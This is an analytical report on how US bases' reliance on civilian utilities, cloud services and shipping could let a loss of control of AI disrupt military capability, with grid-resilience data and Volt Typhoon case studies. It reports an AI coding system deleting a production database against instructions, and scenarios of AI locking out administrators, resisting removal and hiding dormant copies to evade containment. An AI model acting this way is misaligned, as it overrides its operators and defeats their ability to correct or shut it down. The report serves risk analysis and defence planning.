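# Military dependence on civilian power, cloud and logistics as a channel for loss of control of AI

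## What would it mean to lose military capability through civilian AI?

Armed forces buy much of their electricity, computing, shipping and software maintenance from civilian companies. Some of those companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) run parts of their business, though outsiders find it hard to measure how much. If people lost control of an AI system at a utility, a cloud provider or a shipping line, a military unit could lose power, data or transport even though all the military's own equipment still worked. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list critical infrastructure and the military as separate high-stakes settings for AI, without ranking which is more dangerous. The concern here is a failure that spreads from civilian systems to the military.

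In September 2025 the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division sent vehicles and containers through Jacksonville, Florida, for a deployment under US European Command. *SDDC Facilitates 3rd ID Cargo Container and Vehicle Vessel Load* (Bryson, 2025) describes soldiers and civilians filling three vessels at Dames Point, a Jacksonville Port Authority terminal. *ARC Supports Deployment of Spartan Brigade to Europe*, from the commercial shipping line American Roll-On Roll-Off Carrier, describes a separate move through Charleston, in which the line's ship *Endurance* carried over 1,000 pieces of equipment for one of the division's brigades. The division is based at Fort Stewart, Georgia, where a local cooperative, Canoochee EMC, owns and operates the power lines around the post, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. If the planners who match vehicles to trains and ships also used software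 on a commercial cloud, a brigade ordered to deploy from Fort Stewart would depend on civilian organizations for its power lines, planning software, pier and ship, and could fail to leave even if all its tanks worked.

Fort Stewart's arrangement is common in the United States. *Then Now Flint EMC Invades Fort Benning*, from NRECA, the trade association of American electric cooperatives, counts 125 cooperatives that distribute electricity on military sites. At 33 sites, a local cooperative owns the lines under a contract with the US Department of Defense.

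Sealift is the movement of military equipment and supplies by ship, whether the government or a company owns the ship. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as the breakers on the cooperative's lines and the cranes on a pier. A cloud platform's control plane is the part that creates, configures, grants access to and deletes everything else on the platform, including the software that runs there. A base is islanding when it disconnects from the wider grid and runs on its own generation.

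### How much loss of control is enough?

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps that phrase. The new wording plainly includes events from which recovery is possible but "extremely costly", and most of what could happen to a deploying brigade is of that kind.

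The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this definition covers events that have already happened. In one case, a coding system wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.

To sort out the disagreement, they went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees:

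- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its ceiling is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the inflation-adjusted form of a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
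- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

Bounded loss of control matters most for military dependence. Strict loss of control would bring down the armed forces along with everyone else, so their dependence on a port or a utility would hardly matter. One of the eight scenarios, by Kalra and Boudreaux, is close to the Fort Stewart case. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

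Deviation is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control proper, which seems right for national risk planning. But they measure in money and use the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a failure that costs little but persists. Military value depends heavily on timing. A scheduling system that jams a terminal for two days might cost shippers little and still make a brigade miss its sailing. Whether that counts as loss of control depends on whether the terminal's staff could have stopped the system when they tried.

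For a force waiting on a ship, the useful definition of loss of control is that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not they regain control later. This definition also covers narrower software, such as a program that only balances a grid, which the Safety Report's definition excludes.

The definition of "loss of control" is unlikely to be settled soon. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, called it "poorly defined to date". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs instead of damage, on five levels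 that start at normal operation. A base commander would probably find that kind of scale more useful, since the level is meant to change before the power goes off.

### The four links

Harm reaches the force only if four conditions hold at once.

| Link | What must hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The force needs a civilian service for its task | The force can do the task without the service |
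| Authority | An AI system can change or stop the service | The AI system only advises, or lacks the access to act |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, correct or stop that system | Staff overrule it or switch it off |
| Failed fallback | No substitute takes over in time | A generator, a second provider or a manual procedure works |

Authority has two parts, which Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. An affordance is a means of acting on the world, such as a network connection to a breaker, and a permission is the authorisation to use it. An AI system at a utility might be able to read every breaker on the network but not be authorised to open any. Its mistakes would then reach the base only if a human dispatcher acted on them. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids and cloud platforms among the critical environments where such access and permissions would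 make loss of control more serious.

Giving an AI system authority does not necessarily mean losing control of it. A utility that lets an AI system switch breakers keeps control if it can revoke that right in seconds. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, warns that operators' nominal authority may not amount to effective control during an incident. Operators may trust the system's output too much to step in, or the system may act faster than they can check. A dispatcher who approves every recommendation has in effect given the system control of the breakers, even if official procedures leave the decision to the dispatcher.

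People can also lose control without any AI system taking it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control through AI disruption alone, and whether they have lost it depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The cooperative might lose control of a switching program while the division, running on generators, still leaves on schedule. Or the port might keep control of every machine while an outage elsewhere leaves the division unable to decide when it sails.

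Bengio and colleagues judged in the Safety Report of February 2026 that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape their operators' control in the report's severe sense. The Singapore text of July 2026 repeats that judgement but cites the Safety Report for it, so it is not a second, independent opinion. The judgement may soon be out of date, because the Safety Report also estimates that the length of task AI agents can handle alone doubles about every seven months. It also does not cover milder failures that could still delay a ship.

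Breaking any one link protects the force because the harm needs all four. If Fort Stewart could island for as long as it had to, a runaway system at the utility would black out the surrounding counties and leave the base lit. If the utility's staff could switch the system off at once, the base would see a brief outage of a familiar sort. In the notation of probability, with D for dependence, A for authority, L for loss of control and F for failed fallback:

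P(harm) = P(D) × P(A given D) × P(L given D and A) × P(F given D, A and L)

Harm can therefore never be more likely than the least likely link. The "given" terms matter because the links are not independent. In an invented example where each of the four factors is one half, the chance of harm is one in sixteen. But if the backup provider rents the same cloud and runs the same AI model as the main one, the failure that removes the service also removes the substitute. The last factor then rises to one, and the chance of harm doubles to one in eight.

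The chain applies to each service separately, so a base with excellent generators still needs shipping. Regaining control can also cut off a service. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks containment measures by severity, and the most severe include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure to stop an AI system that is working against its operators. A brigade therefore needs a fallback whether the AI system cuts its electricity or the people trying to stop the system do.

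### Disabling and misdirecting

Disabling a military capability makes it unavailable, as when circuit breakers open, cranes stop, or a cloud account disappears along with the loading plan. A misdirected capability still works but is pointed at the wrong task, place or opponent. If software sends a brigade's railcars to Charleston while the ship waits in Jacksonville, it has misdirected the brigade, at least for the few days before the mistake becomes a simple delay.

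Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how a system can go wrong in this way without breaking down. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate competently, but it had learned to reach that spot instead of the coin. A berth planner trained only on peacetime exercises could learn a similar error.

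The difference matters most for fallbacks, because a disabled system is easier to detect and prepare for than one that gives wrong information. A backup generator can start automatically when the voltage drops. If a cargo manifest is plausible but wrong, somebody has to notice the error before the force has any reason to switch to its backup. A company that supplies only electricity can readily cause only the first kind of failure, whereas one that handles a force's data could in principle cause both.

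### Attacks, faults and refusals

Civilian services fail armed forces for many reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. A failure counts as loss of control when no one can any longer stop the system that caused it.

When people use AI to carry out an attack, they still control it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines attackers who use AI to cause $100 billion of damage through the US grid. That would require cutting power to some 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption that any known cyberattack on a grid has caused. Even then, the AI would be doing what its users want, unless the attackers also lost control of it.

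An ordinary malfunction is a fault that the operator can end by ordinary means, such as restarting the system or returning to last week's version. But a malfunction can also cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues list "pure malfunctions", in which the AI system has no wayward goal, alongside misalignment as possible triggers of loss of control. A malfunction becomes a loss of control when a restart or rollback no longer works, or when staff can no longer get in to try one.

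A company that deliberately refuses service keeps control throughout and uses it. The armed force has lost something, and the company has not.

A storm, an intruder and a runaway program can each cut the same power line, and the base then depends on the same generators and fuel. Past failures from any of these causes therefore directly test a base's dependence and its fallbacks, as do exercises. Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield tells its residents that it cuts the power at regular intervals to test the grid and the backup supply. DVIDS describes one such outage, lasting three and a half hours, in which staff checked communications, generators at critical facilities and contingency plans. It went well, though it revealed "key areas for improvement". But the outage was short, and the electric cooperative, Canoochee EMC, worked with the base throughout. The base could not count on either condition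 if the cooperative lost control of its own switching system.

We can learn much less from such cases about authority and loss of control. A storm does not show whether the utility's AI system is allowed to open a breaker. An intrusion is partial evidence, because it proves that someone can reach the breaker from a keyboard and that software with the same credentials could too. A company's refusal shows that it can cut off the service, but not whether an AI system could. None of these cases shows whether staff could regain control of a system that resisted.

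Past outages may even make the fallbacks look better than they are, because storms end on their own and software bugs don't resist repair. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once containment relaxes, so recorded recovery times are best read as a minimum for that kind of event. Evidence on authority has to come from the permissions that utilities, cloud providers and carriers have given their AI systems, and evidence on control from what those systems do when someone tries to overrule them.

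## How far do military bases depend on the commercial electric grid?

For electricity in the United States, dependence is the easiest of the four links to establish. Dale Marks, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for energy and installations, told a congressional hearing that 98 percent of the department's electricity comes from off-base sources, the Center for Climate & Security (2026) reports. It is harder to say whether backup power would fail, because that depends on the length of the outage and the condition of equipment that mostly sits idle.

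### Why bases at home matter in combat

During the two world wars, the American grid supported the fighting mainly by powering factories. Bases used it for searchlights and signal lamps in the first war and for code and listening stations in the second (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, *Powering the Fight*, 2026). The Cold War brought radars, missile sites and computerised command posts, and backup generators to protect them.

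Crews at domestic bases now fly drones that watch over troops abroad and fire in their support. Cyber squadrons disrupt opponents' networks, satellite controllers keep spacecraft working, and analysts process intelligence from overseas fast enough for troops to act on it. A blackout in one of these control rooms would interrupt a fight already under way rather than delay a deployment, as one at Fort Stewart would. Newer weapons also need more power on the ground. Marine Corps officials say that hangars for the F-35 fighter need 150 percent more electricity than those for the older Hornets and Harriers (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, *Electricity demand is rising*, 2026).

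### How the power arrives, and who owns the wires

Electricity for a base travels from a power station over high-voltage transmission lines to one or a few substations, which lower the voltage, and a local utility usually delivers it to the base. With fewer substations, fewer breakers have to open to black out the whole base. In 2008 the Pentagon identified the 34 installations that a blackout would hamper most. A year later, Congress's auditors found that 31 of them used commercial grids as their main source of electricity. Dockery and colleagues argue that this dependence has since deepened.

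The power lines on a base often belong to a company too. In 1997 Congress authorized the armed forces to transfer base electrical systems to utilities. The Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the fence* (2025) counts 369 privatized utility systems in the Army, 174 in the Air Force and 58 in the Navy, though not all of them are electrical. The transfer of an electrical system normally includes the poles, wires, transformers and circuit breakers. Fort Stewart's cooperative owns the base's lines through such a transfer.

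The case for privatisation is mainly about maintenance. Commanders whose bases own their electrical systems tend to spend repair money on more urgent needs and replace equipment only when it breaks. Under a utility contract, the base has to pay the bill, and a regulated utility earns its return by investing in equipment. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Military Utility Privatization Past Present and Future* reports that 49 percent of components were past their design life before transfer and none were five years later. It also reports that unplanned outages fell by 70 percent within seven years. That figure combines electricity with water, and the briefing gives no comparison with bases that kept their own systems, so some of the drop may have other causes. The three people who wrote the Atlantic Council paper, which calls for more privatisation, work in the energy industry.

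Privatisation probably makes ordinary outages rarer, but it also gives a civilian company control of breakers inside the base. If the company operates them remotely, a failure in its control system could cut power between buildings as well as the supply into the base.

### How often the power fails

The Pentagon's annual energy reports count outages at its sites. They listed 2,572 unplanned utility outages for fiscal 2019, 542 of which lasted eight hours or longer, according to *Wired for Defense* (2024), a white paper from the American energy-security group SAFE. Olsen's *Microgrids* gives 3,018 worldwide for fiscal 2020, including 649 of eight hours or longer. In both years, about one outage in five lasted that long. Electrical failures accounted for 87 percent of the 2020 outages.

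SAFE reports more than 6,000 energy outages and over 3,000 days of lost power in fiscal 2021, an average of about half a day per outage. I am wary of calling that a doubling.

The 2021 figure covers "energy outages" in the United States, while the 2020 figure covers unplanned utility outages worldwide, so they may not count the same things. Fiscal year 2021 also included Winter Storm Uri, which caused widespread blackouts in Texas that February.

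Newer outage totals are hard to find. T&D World's *NERC ACORE talk winter weather impacts on power grid* (2023) called the 2021 count the most recent, and the Atlantic Council still relied on it in October 2025. Later counts presumably exist, because the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to send congressional committees an energy report within 240 days of the end of each fiscal year, but the public debate still relies on figures about five years old. None of these totals distinguishes a power loss at a gymnasium from one at a radar.

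### What 99.9 percent allows

By the end of fiscal 2030, American law requires the energy supply for every base's critical missions to be available at least 99.9 percent of the time. The Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* (2021), the memo that puts the law into practice, defines the measure as

Availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

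Availability of 99.9 percent allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. The memo sets stricter levels for some missions, and all the levels apply during long disruptions as well as normal operation.

| Minimum availability | Downtime in a year | Downtime in 14 days | Critical missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 20 minutes | All those not listed below |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes 15 seconds | 12 seconds | Operational headquarters, airfields, naval harbours, munitions sites, most radars, space launch, communications |
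| 99.9999% | About 32 seconds | About 1 second | Missile fields, missile-warning radars, satellite control, cyber operations, biological defence |

An ordinary grid connection can meet the lowest level without a generator. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reports that the average American customer lost about six hours of power a year from 2014 to 2023, which is within that level's limit. In 2024, a bad hurricane year, the average rose to about eleven hours, which exceeds it. The two stricter levels require far more reliability than an ordinary grid connection delivers.

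The Pentagon measures power availability at the critical equipment, not at the utility's meter, so a grid failure does not count as downtime if a substitute takes over at once. But if a satellite control centre's only backup were a generator that took ten seconds to start, three starts would use up nearly all the downtime allowed in a year.

The Atlantic Council puts bases' average power reliability in 2024 at about 0.4 percentage points below the 99.9 percent target. If reliability was 99.5 percent over the year, bases averaged nearly 44 hours without power, five times what the target allows. A few very unreliable bases could account for much of the shortfall, and the average does not show which missions lost power. If the secretary of defense determines by the end of fiscal 2027 that the department will miss the target, the U.S. Code requires a report within 90 days.

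### Batteries, generators and fuel

When the grid fails, a battery keeps computers and other sensitive equipment running until backup power is available. A transfer switch then disconnects the building from the grid and connects it to a diesel generator, which usually serves only that building. From then on, the building depends on the generator's fuel supply. SAFE estimates that a large base has 100 to 200 generators and stores two to seven days' worth of diesel.

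Under Pentagon policy, bases should have 14 days of backup power unless their service sets another figure. The Army and Navy aim for up to 14 days and the Air Force for up to seven. Most bases are still working towards their goals, according to Emanuel and colleagues. A base that stores less fuel than its goal requires has to get the rest from deliveries. In a regional blackout, local fuel suppliers may have no power for their own pumps.

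The emergency diesel generators are the weaker part. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) uses records of past failures to estimate how long a generator will keep running. A generator that gets all its prescribed maintenance has an 80 percent chance of lasting two weeks, while a poorly maintained one has the same chance of lasting only 12 hours.

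The odds that every generator keeps running are much worse across a whole base. If eight critical buildings each have one well-maintained generator and the generators fail independently, the chance that all eight last two weeks is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. With 80 such buildings, it is less than one in fifty million. Marqusee and colleagues expect 13 to 25 percent of the buildings to be without power by the fourteenth day, and nobody can choose which buildings those will be.

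A microgrid solves most of this by connecting the generators to each other, so that any of them can supply any building. Some microgrids add solar panels and batteries. The base can then "island", or run disconnected from the commercial grid, and if a generator breaks, operators can cut power to less important buildings first. With one more generator than the peak load requires, a large base in the same model loses only 0.2 to 1.5 percent of its critical load after two weeks. With poor maintenance, a microgrid fails too, because several generators break down within days.

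Microgrids also bring back some of the dependence they are meant to remove. Marqusee and colleagues warn that they add cyber vulnerabilities and rely on the base's own distribution lines. On a privatised base, those lines may belong to the same utility whose failure caused the blackout. Unlike a hundred separate generators, a microgrid also usually has a common controller that could fail. Some microgrids are designed to limit the cyber risk. The Pentagon plans to put the one at an Army reserve centre on a closed network, according to the Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* papers for fiscal 2026.

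That program is the Pentagon's main fund for such projects. One of them, at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, will automatically separate the depot from Alabama Power's lines and run its critical loads for 14 days or more, according to the Department of Defense. The department's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2023) request sought $634 million for fiscal 2024, with $548 million for construction and $86 million for planning and design. The Atlantic Council complains that Congress gave the program only $548 million, but that figure may be just the construction share. The Atlantic Council counts projects at only ten American installations that year. Elsewhere, diesel remains the usual fallback, at least until the Army's planned microreactors arrive.

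### What failed when bases cut their own power

In a black-start exercise, a base disconnects from the utility and tries to run on backup power alone. The U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* traces the program to research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Congress later made the exercises a legal requirement, and each military department must hold at least five a year through fiscal 2027.

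According to the Atlantic Council, these exercises can expose poor management of electrical loads and faults in supervisory control systems, fuel systems and automatic transfer switches. A faulty transfer switch is especially troublesome because it may leave a building without power even when the generator is running. Staff at Fort Carson in Colorado found discrepancies in grid components and power storage, according to the U.S. Army's *Black Start tests Fort Carson resiliency*.

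Commanders had also misjudged their own bases. McMahon, a Pentagon official whose office ran four early exercises, told Congress that the main lesson was the gap between "what we thought was going to happen versus what actually occurred", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Each exercise cost between $250,000 and $500,000, which seems cheap for finding faults before a war.

Black Start exercises are easier than a real emergency. They cannot last longer than five days, well short of the 14 days set out in policy, and planners are allowed to leave out housing and shops. Little training was under way at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin during its exercise, which probably made the exercise easier, according to DVIDS's *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise test energy resiliency*.

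Many bases seem to do less between exercises. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026), a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that bases do not often check their backup equipment and that some missions have no working backup equipment. The brief is based on 26 interviews and a review of earlier work, so it cannot be used to estimate how many missions lack it.

### When the outage is long

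The clearest case of a base losing combat power in an outage is Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, which lost its electricity from the local grid during the attempted coup of 2016. Olsen writes that the base switched to emergency generators and that fewer combat missions flew from it in support of operations in Iraq and Syria. Olsen takes the account from a master's thesis and doesn't give the number of missions. Still, the case shows that backup power can keep a base open without sustaining its usual level of combat operations.

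Two Pacific typhoons in 2023 showed how much backup power equipment matters to military bases. In May, Typhoon Mawar cut power to 98 percent of customers on Guam. A week later the island's utility had restored only about a quarter of the supply, and the naval base expected to wait several weeks. Andersen Air Force Base used generators and stored fuel to keep its resupply and evacuation flights going. In August, a new microgrid kept Kadena Air Base in Japan operating through another typhoon, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Employing Microgrids for Installation Energy Resilience*. Two weeks of backup power would not have covered the wait expected on Guam, and an outage caused by an attack from a group such as the Chinese state-backed hackers Volt Typhoon could last even longer.

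A base with its own power still depends on the surrounding town for staff, water and telecommunications. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of troops and civilian staff live off base. If their homes have no heat or water, some will stay with their families, and a control room may have power but too few people to operate it. Water can fail separately if the local pumps stop. Telecommunications can fail too. A drone crew needs a data link out of the building, and commercial exchanges have limited battery power and fuel.

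Winter Storm Uri caused several of these failures at once. Dockery and colleagues write that twelve of the fifteen military installations in Texas lost power for several days. The Association of Defense Communities (2024) reports that outages among military families, defence manufacturers and water and gas providers made the damage worse. Bases would have had burst pipes and broken equipment even without any utility outages. Lieutenant General Douglas Gabram, who ran the Army's installations, told Congress that "our aging facilities and systems failed first".

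### Competing with data centres

Demand for electricity is rising quickly, partly because of AI. Emanuel and colleagues cite a forecast that data centres and new factories could raise American demand by as much as 25 percent by 2030. They worry that data-centre companies willing to pay a premium will draw power and new lines away from bases, though this is a prediction based on incentives. A grid with little spare capacity is also less able to absorb a control system's mistakes.

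Most of the people Santos interviewed trusted the high-voltage network and worried more about local lines, which fail more often. Santos nevertheless sees the major risks to bases in the high-voltage network, where a failure can cut power to a whole region. The brief also finds that nobody is clearly responsible for making sure a base gets the power its missions need. State regulators treat a base as one more large customer, and commanders dislike admitting weaknesses that an enemy might use. Santos's case study is Michigan, which has few active bases, so relations may be closer in states where the military has a bigger presence.

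These 2026 accounts are not fully independent, because Wilson Rickerson, who runs an energy resilience consultancy, co-wrote two of them and edited the Belfer brief. Their claim about restoration priority is easier to check because it concerns written rules. Dockery and colleagues find no federal law, regulation or state utility code that requires a utility to restore power to a base before ordinary customers, and even a federal designation as defense critical electric infrastructure does not change the order. California has spared national defence agencies from rotating blackouts since 1980, but that protection covers power shortages, not repairs after damage.

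Bases sometimes help the commercial grid. During a heatwave in August 2020, San Diego's utility asked the Marine Corps air station at Miramar to run on its own microgrid, which freed enough power for about two thousand homes. Dominion Energy, which serves Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, puts hospitals, fire and police stations and water plants ahead of ordinary customers on its restoration list, but the list does not mention defence facilities.

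## What did the Volt Typhoon intrusions show about the utilities that serve bases?

In May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries announced that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into networks on Guam (Scott, *Cyber Attacks, Typhoon Mawar Prompt Guam Cyber Conference*, 2023). Investigators have since found the group in American energy, water and transport networks, sometimes years after it got in. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it ever cut off a service, so the case can show how exposed the utilities are but not how a base would cope without them.

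### The case from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft (2023) reported that Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, with victims in nine sectors, including utilities, shipping and government. It judged with "moderate confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published technical details of the group's methods the same day. The next day, US Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro said the intrusions had affected the Navy (Taipei Times, 2023).

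By February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI had "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves on office networks so they could cross into operational technology and disrupt it. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes access to some networks that had lasted at least five years. In one confirmed case, the hackers had moved into a control system and were in a position to reach a second. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower, but expected any disruption in the United States to hurt Canada too because the two countries' systems are connected.

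In the winter of 2023–24, the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of thousands of hacked routers in homes and small offices that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its traffic. Many of the routers were too old to receive security updates. *Silent Train* (2026), a report from Lumen, the telecommunications company whose researchers had tracked the routers, dates the group's first steady use of a replacement network to November 2023, shortly before the first takedown.

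Official warnings since then mostly concern Chinese hacking more broadly. In August 2025 CISA and its partners described a sustained Chinese campaign for long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world. A year later, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies, according to court records that Jones described in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026). gHale reported in *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that the FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit also issued guidance on QTFY, a China-linked group that has targeted defence contractors. Chinese interest in these networks continues, but QTFY is a separate group, and not every such campaign is the work of Volt Typhoon.

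Lumen published the fullest recent account of Volt Typhoon in October 2026. The company has notified hundreds of victims over three years, including water and energy providers. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the hackers also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The hackers' new network has no fixed set of machines for the FBI to seize. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they assemble a chain of hacked devices in under two minutes, use it for a session of about four hours on average, and clean up afterwards. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko that the company's observations are incomplete.

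### Why the intruders were hard to see

Antivirus software mostly looks for programs that do not belong on a computer, and Volt Typhoon rarely installs any. It gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall, steals an administrator's password, then signs in as that administrator and uses tools that came with the operating system. Security specialists call this "living off the land". The intruder's commands look like ordinary IT work to monitoring software.

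The hackers try to look like legitimate users. According to CISA, they study a victim's staff and routines in advance, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. They delete selected log entries. They also copy the database that holds a Windows network's scrambled passwords, so that they can work out the originals on their own machines. At one organisation they probably took copies from three servers over four years, which would have kept their passwords current. To remove them, a victim therefore has to change the password of every account they may hold, and it may not know which accounts those are.

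Defenders can still watch for odd behaviour, such as an account that signs in from an unusual place or accesses machines it has never needed. Microsoft recommends this, but warns that its own alerts for Volt Typhoon can have unrelated causes. Sorting through false alarms is hard for a small staff. Suppose a utility's administrators carry out 5,000 actions a day and the monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand. The staff would have to distinguish one real intrusion from five false alarms a day, or about 1,500 over ten months.

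*Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports Lumen's finding that the hackers often stay inside a network for only a few hours or even minutes. With valid passwords they can leave and come back, so "five years of access" need not mean that they were inside for most of that time. A utility that searches its network while they are away might find nothing.

### Guam's only power company

The Guam Power Authority is the island's only electricity supplier, and the US Navy, its biggest customer, used 20 percent of its power in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Guam's critical infrastructure is under attack*. That power serves a base with five nuclear-powered attack submarines. The Atlantic Council's *US military readiness in the Pacific requires strengthening Guam's power grid* reports that the Navy has an 18-megawatt backup plant at Orote Point. The Department of Energy (2024) puts the island's annual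 generation at 1.75 million megawatt-hours. A fifth of that is an average draw of about 40 megawatts, more than twice what Orote Point can supply. This rough estimate leaves out the generators at individual buildings, but it suggests that the Navy would have to choose what to keep running in a long outage.

Bloomberg Law's *The US's Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam* (2025) reports that in 2022, before the public had heard of Volt Typhoon, federal agents began visiting Melvyn Kwek, who ran cybersecurity at Guam's power authority. They asked him to look at the network, then asked to look at it themselves. Federal teams later installed monitoring on the island's grid, ports and telecommunications networks. But the authority turned down monitoring from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, because it was uneasy about outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's summary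 of Bloomberg's investigation, *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*.

It is less clear what the agents found. CISA confirmed compromises on Guam without naming the organisations. The authority answered Bloomberg's article by pointing to its certified staff, its own fibre-optic network and a security programme that dates from 2015, according to KUAM's *GPA releases FAQ on cybersecurity efforts following high-profile article*. That answer leaves open whether the authority was compromised. Frank Lujan, the technology chief for about 40 of Guam's government agencies, said there was no sign of a compromise and spoke of the "illusion of Volt Typhoon", TechRadar reports. Lujan's doubt is hard to weigh. Hackers who use ordinary tools and delete logs would leave little for a local official to see, but that reasoning would make it impossible to show that any network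 was clean. The evidence that anyone got into Guam's utility is therefore weaker than the evidence that a large base depends on it, which is firm.

### Ten months in Littleton

Volt Typhoon hackers had been in the systems of the public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, since February 2023 when the FBI alerted it that November, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The utility supplies power and water in an area about 30 miles northwest of Boston. The FBI called its assistant general manager, David Ketchen, about a suspected break-in on a Friday just before Thanksgiving, and federal agents arrived the following Monday.

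The utility had already chosen monitoring from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, through a government-funded programme for public power companies. CyberInsider reports that the monitoring platform had been in place since August, but the utility had not yet fully connected the service in which Dragos analysts search for intruders. After the FBI's call, Dragos rushed that service into use. Its analysts found the hackers using remote-desktop and file-sharing functions to move between machines close to the operational technology.

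Dragos's account is also an advertisement, and SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* notes that it focuses on the benefits of the company's products. The dates are less flattering to the platform, which had been in place for about three months before anyone acted. The first warning came by phone from federal investigators, so the sensors seem to have been of little use until someone was monitoring them.

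A Dragos expert told The Record that the hackers were after operating procedures for the control equipment and data on the grid's physical layout. An attacker can use these to learn which switch feeds which street and what the staff will do when it opens. The hackers took no sensitive customer data, according to Dragos.

Accounts differ on how close the hackers came to controlling the equipment. Dragos lists mixed office and operational traffic on one network among the utility's problems. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article, credits the separation between the two networks with keeping the hackers out of the operational side, although they had entered through a year-old firewall flaw. Perhaps the separation was partial. If it held, the hackers could read about Littleton's breakers but not open them, so in terms of the four links they had no authority over the service.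 The utility rearranged its network afterwards.

The Littleton case matters because many bases rely on utilities that may resemble Littleton's, though Dragos mentions no military customer there. CISA found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important places. Where a local cooperative owns the lines on a base, as at Fort Stewart, an attacker can try the cooperative's networks instead of the Army's well-defended ones. Outside money helps a little, and the programme that Littleton used has awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities, an average of about $440,000 each. CISA's acting head has nevertheless called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable (Geller, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, 2026), and federal strategy has been moving from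 prevention towards recovery.

### Was the aim to hinder a response over Taiwan?

American officials and many analysts think China wants the access so it can slow US forces if it invades Taiwan. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, a case study for a European database of cyber incidents, write that the campaign is assessed to be preparation for a conflict over the island. CISA's core judgement is slightly more general, referring to "a major crisis or conflict with the United States" without specifying what would cause it.

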